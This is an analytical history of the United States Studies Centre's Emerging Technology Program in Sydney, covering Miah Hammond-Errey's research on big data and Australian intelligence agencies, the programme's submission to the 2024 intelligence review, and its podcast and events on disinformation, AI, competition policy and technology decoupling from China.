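# The Emerging Technology Program at the United States Studies Centre, Sydney

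## How the programme began and what it set out to study

The Emerging Technology Program was a small research programme at the United States Studies Centre (USSC), a think tank and teaching centre at the University of Sydney. It studied how data, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect national security and Australia's alliance with the United States. Miah Hammond-Errey, who had spent most of her career as an analyst for the Australian government, built the programme from about 2022 and directed it until 2024.

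### The Centre and its money

The idea for the United States Studies Centre goes back at least to 2004, when President George W. Bush and the Australian prime minister, John Howard, discussed it in the Oval Office. Michael Green, who later became the Centre's chief executive, was there as a member of Bush's National Security Council staff. When the Centre announced his appointment, Green recalled that Australians, especially the young, had a poor opinion of America in 2004 because of the Iraq war. The Centre was meant to explain the United States and the alliance to a generation that knew little about how the two countries had fought together in both world wars.

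Howard announced a A$25 million federal endowment in 2006. The University of Sydney won the right to host the Centre, which opened in 2007 and took its first students in 2008, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Mission and history*. The American Australian Association, a privately funded non-profit in New York, administered the endowment and is the university's partner in the Centre. The New South Wales government, companies and private donors have also contributed money. In 2023 the Centre had 31 employees and revenue of about A$13 million.

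The United States Studies Centre offers undergraduates a major or an honours year in American Studies. It also offers postgraduate subjects and sends students to the United States for study and internships. Its policy research is written for government and business as much as for scholars. The Foreign Policy and Defence Program began in 2011.

Government grants fund some of this research. The Australian Department of Defence helped fund the United States Studies Centre's *State of the United States* (2022), a report on the Biden administration's agenda. Smith (2023), in *Integrating deterrence into defence science and technology cooperation*, acknowledged a grant from the same department and added that the views were his own. The Centre calls itself independent and non-partisan, and a grant does not prove that the funder influenced the findings. But part of the Centre's stated purpose is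 to strengthen Australia's relationship with the United States, so its technology programme would probably focus on how the allies can work together more than on whether Australia should distance itself from the United States.

### The expansion of 2022

Green came to Sydney from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where he was senior vice president for Asia. The United States Studies Centre expected him in May 2022, but he later said he arrived in August. In the Centre's notice of his appointment, he promised more "agenda-shaping" as well as analysis. His method would be to bring business, civil society and national security scholars together to work through the same problems.

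The Emerging Technology Program began in 2022. The United States Studies Centre also hired Hayley Channer, a former defence official, and John Kunkel, a trade economist who had been chief of staff to Prime Minister Scott Morrison, for an Economic Security Program due to launch in December that year. The two programmes' subjects overlapped from the start, since Green's case for the economic programme mentioned "technology decoupling", the deliberate separation of American and Chinese technology supply chains, markets and standards. When the centre later added two members to its board, Green listed emerging technology first among alliance subjects.

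The Centre calls this its first technology programme. Its researchers had already written on technology, but the work had no standing programme with its own director. Brendan Thomas-Noone, a research fellow, wrote a report on US–China competition, and the accompanying webinar, *Tech wars*, covered what that rivalry meant for Australian universities and start-ups.

Green explained the reasons for a technology programme at *Technology, innovation and strategic competition*, a public discussion held by the United States Studies Centre in Canberra in about March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4. Green cited it alongside quantum technology, big data, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons, and argued that such technologies raise questions no single government can settle. The programme was to bring together universities, large technology companies, banks, government and the security agencies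 to look for policy solutions. This applied the convening idea in his appointment notice to technology.

### The founding director

Hammond-Errey moved to the USSC between March and the start of December 2022, but the exact date of her appointment is uncertain. In March she was still at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank in Canberra, whose *Funding and team* (2022) lists her in a project team of eight. APO's *Miah Hammond-Errey* includes among her publications an ASPI report on Solomon Islands that came out on 5 October, but she may have left before it appeared. Her earliest dated work for the USSC is a policy paper of 5 December.

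Before ASPI she had worked for the federal government. According to *Miah Hammond-Errey*, a profile from the London defence institute RUSI, she led analysis and communications in Australia, Europe and Asia over about 18 years and received an Operations Medal for intelligence leadership. Riley, in *Dr Miah Hammond-Errey, Founder, Technology & Security Podcast*, credits her with a "pivotal role" in the investigation of MH17, the Malaysia Airlines flight brought down by a missile over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

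Her doctorate grew out of that career. In Digital Rights Watch's *Interview with Dr Miah Hammond-Errey* (2024), she said she had already watched technology change security work from the inside by the time a university offered her a PhD scholarship. The research and her later posts persuaded her that a government cannot fix its security weaknesses without also fixing weaknesses in privacy. She admitted that this is an unusual position for someone from the intelligence world. It helps explain why a national security programme spent so much effort on commercial data.

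Hammond-Errey's PhD is from Deakin University, according to the author's note in her book *Big Data, Emerging Technologies and Intelligence*. Green said it was from the Australian National University when he introduced her in Canberra, but her degree from there is a master's in national security policy. For the doctorate she interviewed almost 50 people inside Australia's intelligence agencies, and she later drew on those interviews for a 2023 policy brief and the book, published in 2024.

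Before she joined the Centre, she set out her general view of technology in the Lowy Institute's *Big data and national security*. She loosely defined big data as data too large for people to process by hand. She described a "big data landscape" made up of three features that matter for security: abundant data, networks that connect people and devices, and technology in nearly every part of life.

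Hammond-Errey argued that data collected for commercial purposes could threaten national security. Companies collect data to sell it or target advertising, and it is worth more when it describes an identifiable person more closely. One broker, Acxiom, was said to hold 3,000 data points on each of 500 million consumers. The airline Qantas, which she chose as an ordinary example, collected passport photographs, health and dietary details, bank accounts and locations from its 13 million frequent flyers. Anyone with the means, including foreign states, can buy such data or obtain it by hacking. She identified three threats: armed forces can use the data to find targets and to know more than their opponents, surveillance becomes cheap enough for many more actors, and propagandists can tailor messages to the people they want to influence. She wanted the government to give critical data the same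 priority as critical digital infrastructure.

Hammond-Errey counted AI and machine learning as part of big data, because analysts use them to draw conclusions from it, and she complained that "AI" was often a marketing phrase. This approach was reasonable in early 2022, when most AI relevant to national security sorted, matched or predicted from large collections of records. It fits less well with general-purpose models that write software or carry out long tasks by themselves, because much of the security concern is about what the model can do rather than whose data somebody holds.

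At ASPI she also became interested in information operations, which are organised efforts by states to influence what people believe. According to RUSI, she ran the institute's team on the subject. The Solomon Islands report measured how far Chinese Communist Party messages spread online and how Facebook users responded to them. The Strategist's *How the Chinese Communist Party is spreading lies in Solomon Islands* (2022) summarises the results. Chinese state media had little reach, and readers mostly reacted badly to it. Articles that Chinese officials placed in local newspapers did much better because readers trusted those newspapers.

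That interest shaped her first dated paper for the Centre. In *Dealing with disinformation*, Hammond-Errey (2022) asked the Australian and American foreign and defence ministers, just before their annual meeting, to set up a "Track 1.5" task force of officials and outside experts. It would have separate working groups on information, infrastructure and the public's ability to resist manipulation. She also proposed that any data set covering more than about a quarter of either country's population should count as critical and carry extra duties for the company that holds it. Another proposal was to fund local and regional broadcasters, a remedy that suits the Solomon Islands findings.

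The evidence for urgency was weaker. In a survey that the Centre ran in September 2022, 70 per cent of American respondents were "very concerned" about misinformation. The survey did not measure how much harm disinformation had done or whether a task force would reduce it. The paper's recommendations do not mention AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT five days before the paper was published.

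### The first agenda

The programme's earliest known statement of purpose is a short, undated text on the United States Studies Centre's *Emerging Technology* page. It sets the programme's focus as the most critical technology challenges facing Australia, the United States and their partners, and covers opportunities as well as threats. It defines emerging technologies as those "still in development" or whose practical uses are "largely unrealised", and lists AI, quantum technology, big data and electronic warfare as examples. Quantum technology uses the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales for computing, sensing or communication. Electronic warfare uses radio and radar signals to detect, jam or deceive an enemy.

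The examples do not fit the definition very well. Armed forces have jammed each other's radios for more than a century, and Hammond-Errey's Lowy paper describes big data as already present almost everywhere. In practice, the programme counted a technology as "emerging" if policymakers had not yet absorbed its effects on security. This let a small team choose its subjects freely, but it left the programme's scope without a clear boundary.

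Three of the four examples also fall under AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. The pact is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part, Pillar II, covers shared work on advanced technologies. In the United States Studies Centre's *More than submarines*, Jennifer Jackett, a fellow in the Foreign Policy and Defence Program, listed the Pillar II capabilities as quantum, cyber, AI, undersea systems, hypersonics and electronic warfare. Big data, on which Hammond-Errey had written her doctorate, is the only one of the programme's four examples missing from Jackett's list.

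An older and closer partnership, Five Eyes, is also part of the background to the programme's research. Through it, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence. The members rely on each other to keep secrets, so a technology that makes this harder in one country is a problem for all five.

Export controls, also on Green's list in Canberra, are government limits on selling a technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. They had become urgent in the programme's first year, when the US Department of Commerce restricted the supply of advanced computer chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022. American officials described the measures as "targeted". Laurenceson (2022), who directs a research institute on Australia–China relations in Sydney, called them the start of a policy of containing China, Australia's largest trading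 partner, and complained that Australians had hardly noticed. Export controls can also obstruct allies, because an American company may need a licence before it shares military technology with an Australian one.

The programme's first questions about AI concerned its use and regulation. The Canberra discussion covered the effects of AI and automation on jobs, innovation and inequality. Green's wider list included public literacy, ethics, privacy and national security. Hammond-Errey soon added market power and the consequences of AI for intelligence agencies. She discussed market power with the Australian minister responsible for competition policy in the United States Studies Centre's *AI and competition, evaluating government and the role of regulators*, and her doctoral interviews had prepared her to study the consequences for intelligence agencies.

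Neither the statement of purpose nor Green's list covers whether developers can keep advanced AI systems under control, or how governments should test these systems for dangerous abilities. They also omit Australia's access to the most capable models, which occupied the Centre in 2026. The statement is only two sentences long, and few foreign policy institutes were asking these questions in 2022. But the omissions are consistent with the Lowy paper, which treats AI as important mainly for what it lets companies and states do with data about people.

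### A team of two

The programme had very few people to cover all this. The United States Studies Centre listed only Hammond-Errey and one research associate, Tom Barrett, as the project team for the podcast, the programme's main public product. Others may have helped without being credited, and the programme could borrow visiting fellows and colleagues from elsewhere in the Centre.

Barrett was a generalist. He had worked on climate, education and fiscal policy at the Blueprint Institute, an Australian think tank, where he also managed events and raised funds, according to the United States Studies Centre's profile *Tom Barrett*. His honours thesis at the University of Sydney examined how China and other countries behave in elections for the United Nations' specialised agencies. The same profile lists his emerging technology post under the Economic Security Program, probably because of a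 later reorganisation. Neither he nor Hammond-Errey had a background in engineering or computer science, and the programme's work would rely on interviews, policy analysis and conversations with people who built or regulated the technology.

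## Research on data, secrecy and Australia's intelligence agencies

The programme's main research drew on Hammond-Errey's doctoral interviews, which she first used at the Centre in *Secrecy, sovereignty and sharing*, a policy brief of 9 February 2023. She argued that digital data was straining three things Australian intelligence agencies depend on: their ability to keep secrets, the legal distinction between Australians and foreigners, and their ways of sharing information with each other (Hammond-Errey 2023). The same interviews supported a submission to a government review later that year and a book that Routledge published in January 2024.

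### The agencies and the law

Ten agencies make up Australia's National Intelligence Community (NIC). Six of them, or their predecessors, already formed a group before 2017:

- The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) intercepts foreign communications and works on cyber security.
- The Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) gathers intelligence about people and organisations overseas.
- The Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation works from maps and imagery.
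- The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) investigates threats such as espionage and terrorism.
- The Defence Intelligence Organisation writes assessments for the defence minister and department.
- The Office of National Intelligence (ONI) writes assessments for the prime minister and coordinates the whole community.

After a 2017 review, the government expanded the national intelligence community to include the Federal Police, the Criminal Intelligence Commission, the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC and the Department of Home Affairs.

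Several legal distinctions limit what each agency may do. Many go back to Justice Robert Hope, who led two royal commissions on intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025), by former senior officials Heather Smith and Richard Maude, explains the reasons for these distinctions.

Hope wanted to separate collecting intelligence from assessing it. People who spend their careers intercepting calls may overrate what calls reveal, so a different agency judges what all the sources mean together. The American Central Intelligence Agency, by contrast, both collects and assesses intelligence.

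Staff of Australia's foreign intelligence agencies have broad immunity for otherwise unlawful acts overseas. They have much less in Australia, where the attorney-general must issue a warrant to ASIO before anyone uses otherwise unlawful means to collect foreign intelligence. The foreign intelligence agencies also need a minister's authorisation before they produce intelligence on an Australian, wherever the person is. One ground for authorisation is that the person is working for a foreign power.

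Hammond-Errey listed two further distinctions, between foreign and security intelligence and between security intelligence and policing. She thought that practice had arguably blurred all these distinctions, but that Australia had kept them.

### The evidence

Hammond-Errey did the research between 2017 and 2021. She interviewed 47 senior officials, operational decision-makers and technologists, between one and ten from each agency. The study also included the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who checks the agencies' conduct, and some outside experts, mostly former agency heads or technical specialists. She called it the first known empirical study of the inner workings of all ten agencies.

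Interviews like these are good evidence of a problem and of how officials understand it. An analyst who has to carry a disk to another building knows that the network does not reach there. When people in several agencies describe the same obstacle, it is probably real, although officials who want new computers have a reason to emphasise the faults of their current ones.

The interviews cannot show how common a problem is, because one person may speak for an entire agency and the brief reports "a consistent theme" without saying how many people raised it. They also cannot show whether a problem made intelligence worse, since nobody compared the agencies' assessments with later events. Outsiders cannot repeat the study without similar access. The NIC was new when the interviews began, so some complaints may describe the early years of a merger. The last interviews took place before ChatGPT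 was released.

### Secrecy

Hammond-Errey divided secrecy into three parts. The first is covert collection, where an agency may need to hide that it is collecting at all, as when officers search a house and notify the owner later. It may also need to hide what its equipment can do, or that it is using that equipment on a particular target. These secrets last for different lengths of time. A terrorism investigation may need secrecy only until officers act, while the name of a recruited agent needs protection indefinitely.

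She predicted that "very little is likely to remain secret forever", because outsiders can infer what an agency is doing from the large amount of data that now exists. In a lecture released as Technology and Security's *Special Episode*, she described how her "big data landscape" makes hiding harder. Movements that nobody recorded before are now recorded, and digital connectivity lets people collect and analyse those records as events happen. The same connectivity makes it very difficult for people or objects, including phones and warships, to move undetected. The prediction is plausible, but the interviews do not test it. She advises agencies to decide which secrets matter most if they cannot hide everything, and this advice does not depend on the prediction.

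The second part of her argument about secrecy concerns storage. Agencies traditionally split information into compartments so that a spy in one cannot betray the rest, but software that looks for patterns works best on the largest possible collection. A telephone number in one agency's files may mean nothing until it is matched to a bank transfer in another's. Joining the files reveals the connection, but it also lets one thief or careless employee expose both sets. The 2017 review had already warned of this. It is the strongest part of her argument because both the benefit and the risk follow from how the systems work.

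The third part is selective release. The United States declassified intelligence in the days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and had earlier published an assessment of Russian activity in the 2016 US election. Governments now share intelligence with companies, voters and foreign publics as well as officials, and each release may help an opponent work out how an agency got the information.

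Two months after the brief, Hammond-Errey discussed the Pentagon leaks in a question-and-answer piece for the United States Studies Centre. Classified American documents on Ukraine, North Korea, Iran and China had spread across social media, and US authorities had arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. She said that older leaks usually involved small batches that reached a limited audience, whereas this one had sent "entire data sets to a global audience". She recommended that agencies assess security clearance holders continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

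The case supports her point about audiences better than her point about data. Teixeira allegedly photographed printed briefings and posted the pictures on Discord, a messaging platform. The internet gave the leak a global audience, but photographing paper doesn't require a large linked database. Continuous checks on staff address that risk more directly than changing how agencies store data.

### Nationality and jurisdiction

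Hammond-Errey's second claim, about the legal distinction between Australians and foreigners, is that modern communications can hide both where a message came from and the sender's nationality. A landline connected two fixed points, but a person today uses several devices and accounts, and the data may belong to a company in one country and sit on a server in another.

Suppose ASD is looking for information about a foreign weapons programme and collects a message from an online service. The sender's account has a nickname but no telephone number. The message went through a server in Singapore, and the sender used software that disguises a device's location.

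ASD's legal options depend on the sender's nationality and location, which it does not know. If the sender is a foreigner abroad, the special protections for Australians do not apply. If the sender is an Australian living abroad, ASD needs a minister's authorisation to produce intelligence on them. If the sender is in Sydney, ASD also loses most of the immunity it has overseas, and intrusive collection may require a warrant issued to ASIO.

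ASD could try to identify the sender by examining more messages, contacts or account records, but it would then learn more about someone who may have legal protection. If it stops looking, it may lose a foreign target. It could presume that anyone outside Australia is foreign until evidence shows otherwise, but it does not know where the sender is. Evidence of a foreign passport would not rule out that the sender is Australian, because the sender could be a dual citizen. An analyst might resolve one such case by hand, but a system that collects millions of messages needs rules to sort them.

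Hammond-Errey asked, without proposing a rule, how agencies could assure the government and the public that they were staying within the law. In her lecture, she said some agencies call this task "collecting compliantly". She also admitted that "nationality" would have been more accurate than "sovereignty", which she had chosen because it began with the same letter as the other two words in the title.

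The brief's conclusion also overstates the claim. In the main text, she wrote that agencies cannot always tell a person's nationality from small pieces of data, but in the conclusion she wrote that it was "simply no longer possible" to do so from data or location alone. The first version is easier to defend because many data sets contain passport numbers.

Smith and Maude agreed that technology had made geography a less reliable guide to which intelligence is foreign, but they wanted to keep the legal distinctions because these protect civil liberties. One agency showed them case studies in which it needed to conduct foreign intelligence work inside Australia, and they recommended that the government review the rules for such work as a whole. They also repeated a 2019 legal review's call for a single new law on electronic surveillance. The review had found the existing laws highly inconsistent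 and full of outdated assumptions about technology.

### Sharing

The third claim rests most directly on the interviews. The six original agencies mostly work on Secret and Top Secret networks, while the four newer ones mostly use Protected, a lower classification. Engineers deliberately made it hard to move information between these networks. Interviewees told Hammond-Errey that staff still shared information on paper and disks or by emailing group inboxes, and that no email or video system connected all ten agencies. Ministers and other government departments also had trouble getting intelligence digitally and on time.

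She wanted agencies to share more with universities, companies and state governments, because foreign spies and hackers now target them too. She also wanted agencies to use more outside data, for example by matching lists of people who buy weapons or chemicals against their own intelligence records, ideally in real time. This could reveal a plot early, but most buyers on such a list would be farmers, hobbyists and businesses with lawful reasons for their purchases. The brief calls for stronger oversight of big data but does not specify when a match would justify an investigation.

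### The submission to the 2024 review

The government announced an independent review of the NIC in September 2023 and invited public submissions until late November. Hammond-Errey and Barrett wrote the United States Studies Centre's submission. Much of it repeats the brief, sometimes word for word, but it adds more detailed proposals.

Hammond-Errey and Barrett suggested one cloud provider for all ten agencies, preferably an Australian-controlled one. A single provider would give the agencies common security standards and more bargaining power. It could also make them all depend on one company, and the two wrote only that security should remain paramount. They wanted the reviewers to check whether ONI had built the shared data environment that the 2017 review had asked for. They also proposed a review of the analyst's future role, including whether some processes could do without analysts.

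They proposed managing secrecy through a central function that would work with the agencies' public-facing staff on transparency. Parliamentarians would learn about the tension between secrecy and openness in an existing Australian National University course, and state legislators would receive similar training. Shared classified buildings near transport in the major cities would let staff from different agencies work together and might help with recruitment.

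The second half of the submission covers trust and alliances. In a newspaper article that accompanied the brief, Hammond-Errey had written that growing secrecy reduced public trust. In the submission, she and Barrett conceded that nobody had comprehensively surveyed Australians' trust in their intelligence agencies. Her earlier claim was therefore a conjecture, which her interviews with insiders could not have tested. Hammond-Errey and Barrett proposed an annual survey, which ONI might lead, and a way for the public to raise concerns about the agencies. They also quoted Susan Gordon, a former senior American intelligence official, who said on the programme's podcast that sharing some intelligence with the people it affects builds trust.

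Trust was also a problem within the intelligence community. The submission describes tension between the six original agencies and the four newer ones, and asks the reviewers to find ways to build mutual respect. It also reports that the agencies that focused on foreign collection thought less about their legitimacy at home.

They asked for funded research on intelligence cooperation within Five Eyes and with Japan and South Korea. They wanted Five Eyes technical work, which intelligence agencies lead, to connect with the defence-led work under AUKUS. They also suggested helping Pacific countries collect and analyse their own intelligence.

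### What the reviewers recommended

The government released the public version of the review on 21 March 2025. It contains 67 recommendations, several of which resemble the Centre's proposals.

| Proposal in the submission | Closest recommendation or finding in the published review |
|---|---|
| One cloud provider, preferably sovereign | Agencies should plan their move to the sovereign Top Secret cloud that the government announced in July 2024 |
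| Common frameworks for sharing data | Agencies should catalogue their data so that others can find and use it |
| A central transparency function | ONI and policy agencies should write a policy for declassifying and releasing intelligence; no central function |
| Training for federal and state parliamentarians | An introductory briefing for ministers and their cleared staff, and education for policy officials |
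| Shared classified buildings in major cities | The Department of Finance and the NIC should examine options for working outside Canberra |
| More movement of staff | A mobility programme within the NIC and a talent exchange with private industry |
| An advisory board for agencies and oversight bodies | A panel of technical advisers for the oversight bodies |
| An annual survey of public trust | No matching recommendation |
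| Funded research on alliances | No matching recommendation |

The similarities do not show that the Centre influenced the reviewers. The 2017 review had already recommended a shared computing environment, and Hammond-Errey mentioned in a February 2023 brief that a national cloud was in development. The reviewers could also consult all ten agencies, and they listed 26 public submissions. A proposal's absence from the published review is weak evidence that the reviewers rejected it, because the government removed or altered some recommendations before publication.

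The reviewers cited the Centre's work in two footnotes to their report, neither of them attached to a recommendation. One cites the submission, along with two others, on the government's duty to protect personal information from data breaches. One of those two submissions came from Olivia Shen, who later directed the Centre's technology work. The other footnote cites an article by Hammond-Errey for the view that good intelligence is purposeful, actionable, useful to its reader and unbiased.

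Hammond-Errey called secrecy a defining characteristic of intelligence, while the reviewers, Smith and Maude, called it important "but not defining", since valuable information may be public. They also gave AI much more attention than the submission had, recommending common principles for its use across the NIC, training for senior officers, governance rules in each agency and a legal review.

The government promised ONI A$44.6 million over four years to begin work on priorities, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Release 2024 Independent Intelligence Review*. This is about A$11 million a year, or roughly 0.25 per cent of the A$4.5 billion that the intelligence community received in 2023. The announcement highlighted economic security, crisis warning and preparedness, and intelligence from public sources, none of which was a main theme of the submission. The Strategist's *AI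 is reshaping security, and the intelligence review sets good direction* described most of the recommendations as incremental, which might be expected because the reviewers had found that the agencies were performing well.

### The book and its critics

*Big Data, Emerging Technologies and Intelligence* extends the brief's argument over 212 pages, with further chapters on social harms, privacy, ethics and trust. Hammond-Errey argues that data has changed both what counts as national security and how agencies produce intelligence. She also argues that a few technology companies now hold data and computing power that governments depend on. In her lecture she pointed to the satellite companies Viasat and Starlink, whose networks mattered in the war in Ukraine.

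RUSI held an event on the book in May 2024. The most substantial review came from Glenn Gerstell, general counsel of the US National Security Agency from 2015 to 2020. In *Book Review*, written for the American national security publication The Cipher Brief, he called the book thoughtful and comprehensive and recommended it for university courses. He thought most of its Australian material applied equally to the United States and Britain. But he found "nothing pathbreaking" for readers who had followed the debate. He also credited Hammond-Errey with the observation that big data is really about the ability to search and combine large data sets. *Big Data Landscape Fuels Emerging Technologies*, the book's first chapter, quotes that line from a 2012 paper by boyd and Crawford.

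Gerstell wanted more about AI and suspected that the interviewees had not said much about it. The dates of the interviews make this likely.

His more serious complaint was that the book calls big data "transformational" without examining whether it makes intelligence more useful to policymakers. He asked where assessments would become more accurate, how analysis might become faster, and whether privacy law or limits on moving data across borders would cancel the gains.

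The book describes how officials absorb intelligence when they already have too much to read, and why agencies on different networks struggle to combine what they know. These problems could plausibly explain, in part, why more data might not produce better decisions. In *Big data, emerging technologies and the characteristics of ‘good intelligence’*, Hammond-Errey used the same 47 interviews to examine what good intelligence is. She found that it must be timely, purposeful, actionable, accurate, unbiased and of added value to its intended audience, and concluded that all six requirements still matter when data is abundant.

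This gives Gerstell a standard for judging the effects of big data, but it does not show what those effects are. A faster assessment might be less accurate, and a larger data set might add bias along with detail. Finding out would require comparing classified assessments made with and without the new methods against what later happened. Only the agencies and their overseers have those records.

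## The podcast and events on US–Australia technology cooperation

Hammond-Errey also questioned officials on the record. She hosted the United States Studies Centre's podcast *Technology and Security*, which began on 27 February 2023, less than three weeks after her brief on secrecy. Twelve monthly episodes and one special came out under the Centre's name, the last on 22 January 2024. They ran for 34 to 44 minutes, and most had a single guest, who discussed current policy and alliances, gave some career advice and recommended something to read.

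The guests were mostly senior people who made technology policy or tried to influence it. They included a federal minister, several academics, Australia's online safety regulator, policy staff from Google and Canva, and officials from the signals agency ASD and the Department of Home Affairs. In the interviews described here, Hammond-Errey asked short, open questions and rarely disputed an answer, so the recordings are better evidence of what the guests thought than of whether they were right.

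Hammond-Errey kept the podcast, *Technology and Security*, when she left the Centre. According to the episode notes, her guests in 2024 included David Omand, a former head of the British signals agency GCHQ, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In November she interviewed Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company and warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, a risk the programme's first agenda did not cover. She later made a fourth season, which included an episode on AI governance and standards.

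### Releasing secrets and countering disinformation

The first guest was Jessica Hunter, who ran an ASD division responsible for data collection and offensive cyber operations. In the United States Studies Centre's *Emerging technologies and signals intelligence*, Hammond-Errey asked her about intelligence and technology as "statecraft", or tools for getting results in foreign affairs, as when the United States released intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine. Hunter replied that ASD declassifies information regularly, often to help the victim of a cyber attack or to warn another country. How much it releases depends on its relationship with the recipient, and she expected the practice to differ between war and peace.

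Her most concrete example came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when criminals overseas targeted Australians who received government support payments. ASD knew where the criminals were and what technology they used. It had to weigh the benefit of warning people against the risk of losing its source, since criminals who learn they are being watched can change their methods. ASD passed information to industry to reduce the scams and ran its own operations to disrupt the criminals.

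In the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligence, AI and AUKUS*, Susan Gordon, a former principal deputy director of US national intelligence, used several events to explain why American agencies had become more open. Edward Snowden's disclosures forced agencies to defend surveillance that they had never discussed in public. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, a mapping agency realised that its imagery could help contain the disease. After the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Britain, agencies revealed that Russia had used a nerve agent because they could not otherwise rebut its denials. They published their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election because American voters were the target.

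Gordon thought the Ukraine disclosures were meant to win the trust of allies and to reach the American public before Russia's version did. She had helped lead the agencies through part of this period, so she is a good witness to how officials justified the change. Her claim that disclosure builds trust, which the programme repeated in its submission to the intelligence review, is harder to establish. Ukraine is a favourable case because the warning was correct, and a public warning that proved false would probably reduce trust.

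In the United States Studies Centre's *Synthetic biotech, DARPA for intelligence and AI regulation*, Jason Matheny, head of the American research institute RAND and a former White House technology official, said that the main limit on Russian and Chinese disinformation campaigns had been the human labour they required. AI could remove that limit, and investigators could not reliably tell generated text, or some generated images, from the real thing. He expected detection to become a permanent contest between forgers and investigators. He preferred embedding watermarks or cryptographic signatures in the media, and pointed out that similar methods had made counterfeit money a minor nuisance.

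The comparison with money is imperfect because a central bank controls the supply of genuine notes, while nobody controls all the software that can write text or make pictures. A propagandist can choose a model that doesn't mark its output. Signing authentic media instead would avoid this problem, but only if most publishers did it and people checked the signatures.

Gordon was somewhat more hopeful. She said a fake video usually imitates only one kind of evidence, while an intelligence agency can check it against times, places and other data. She expected this advantage to shrink as fakes improved. It also helps agencies more than voters, who see only the video.

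Matheny never connected Five Eyes with combating AI-generated disinformation, although the description of his episode lists this as a topic. He praised the partnership for its candour and its sharing of information and technology, and thought a "Five Eyes Plus" with more members might suit some intelligence topics. Hammond-Errey made a more specific proposal in December 2022, for an Australian–American task force on disinformation.

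### Leigh and Atkinson on AI, regulation and industry

The programme's Canberra event in March 2023 produced more disagreement than the podcast interviews. The United States Studies Centre brought together Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australia's assistant minister for competition, and Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They had written reports together in 2001. Hammond-Errey moderated.

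Both men welcomed AI and expected it to raise productivity. Leigh thought it would assist workers in a huge number of jobs, and that countries whose people kept learning throughout their careers would gain most. He wanted to connect free online courses with formal qualifications. Atkinson objected to favouring technology that assists workers over technology that replaces them. He said nobody regrets that machines replaced the boys who used to reset bowling pins. He wanted the median American income to rise from about US$60,000 to US$150,000. He thought this would take a great deal of automation, with income support and training for those who lost their jobs.

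Atkinson dismissed fears of mass unemployment. His think tank had compared American occupations decade by decade since 1870 and found the greatest upheavals in the 1890s and 1950s. The rate at which Americans lost jobs through no fault of their own had fallen since 1995, reaching its lowest level shortly before the pandemic. These figures are good evidence that computers had not already caused unusual disruption, but much weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, because they end before ChatGPT existed.

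Their sharpest disagreement was over technology platforms. Leigh said that Apple, Facebook, Instagram and Google had each won a majority of their markets within 20 years and could misuse that position. Apple, for example, took 30 per cent of what app developers earned from in-app purchases. The government was considering special rules for designated platforms and an economy-wide ban on unfair trading practices. Leigh also wanted fewer acquisitions like Facebook's purchase of Instagram.

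Atkinson replied that social networks naturally concentrate because each new user makes them more valuable to the others. Few people would want to post the same birthday photograph on two rival versions of Facebook. The services were free, and surveys found that people would demand large sums to give them up. He wanted regulators to punish specific anti-competitive conduct rather than company size.

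Leigh answered that gambling addicts would also demand a lot of money to stop playing poker machines, which does not prove that the machines benefit society. This is a sound objection to measuring social value by what people would demand, but his own evidence of harm was also incomplete. He noted that teenagers' mental health had worsened since smartphones and social media spread, but timing alone cannot establish the cause. Atkinson cited a Facebook study in which about 20 per cent of teenagers reported that the service worsened their body image, while 50 per cent felt better about themselves. He mentioned that he sat on a content advisory group for TikTok, which is relevant to his defence of the platforms' efforts.

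They also disagreed about industrial policy. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more than US$50 billion to expand domestic chip manufacturing. Atkinson said Americans were good at scientific discovery but weaker at engineering and production, and that the act was largely an attempt to correct this. He thought a government should not choose between two battery designs but could decide that the country must be able to make batteries. Leigh doubted that governments were good at choosing industries and preferred to spend on broad education and conditions that help new firms.

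They disagreed because they saw other countries' success differently. Leigh argued that Australians gain when foreigners invent a medicine or make cheaper solar panels. Atkinson agreed about local services such as rubbish collection, but said that countries compete for a limited share of advanced manufacturing. He believed cheap Chinese panels had bankrupted more inventive firms elsewhere, and noted that solar patents peaked in 2009. Both could be right about solar power, since buyers may gain from low prices now but miss out on better panels later.

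The programme had advertised data sovereignty as a topic, but the speakers barely discussed it. Green raised it in his closing remarks, warning that data localisation rules, which keep data within a country, might discourage American companies from investing in Australia.

### How far to decouple

Green and Hammond-Errey returned to the subject of China in August 2023 with *Decoupling, de-risking and tech diplomacy*, in which they played clips from six earlier guests and commented on them. Hammond-Errey said that decoupling in practice meant "a phased reduction of technological interdependence" rather than a complete break. For instance, an American company might keep selling coffee in China while moving its electronics suppliers to Vietnam and ending exports of its most advanced equipment.

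None of the six argued for complete separation from China. Atkinson, in a clip from his visit to Sydney, wanted to sell China as many older computer chips as possible, roughly those at 30 nanometres and above, and withhold newer ones with military uses. He reasoned that every sale would earn money for American research and deny it to a Chinese competitor. Gordon supported moving critical supply chains to safer countries, but thought excluding Chinese students would deprive the United States of talent. Leigh asked people to distinguish China's leaders from its citizens and from Chinese Australians.

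Green favoured "selective decoupling", particularly in advanced chips. He credited the CHIPS Act, the American export controls of October 2022, and an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the machines that print the finest circuits. He thought technology companies were no longer debating whether to reduce their dependence on China, only where to move. People he had met in the Japanese industry believed that China would not close its 10-to-15-year gap in advanced chip manufacturing and had lost the semiconductor race for AI.

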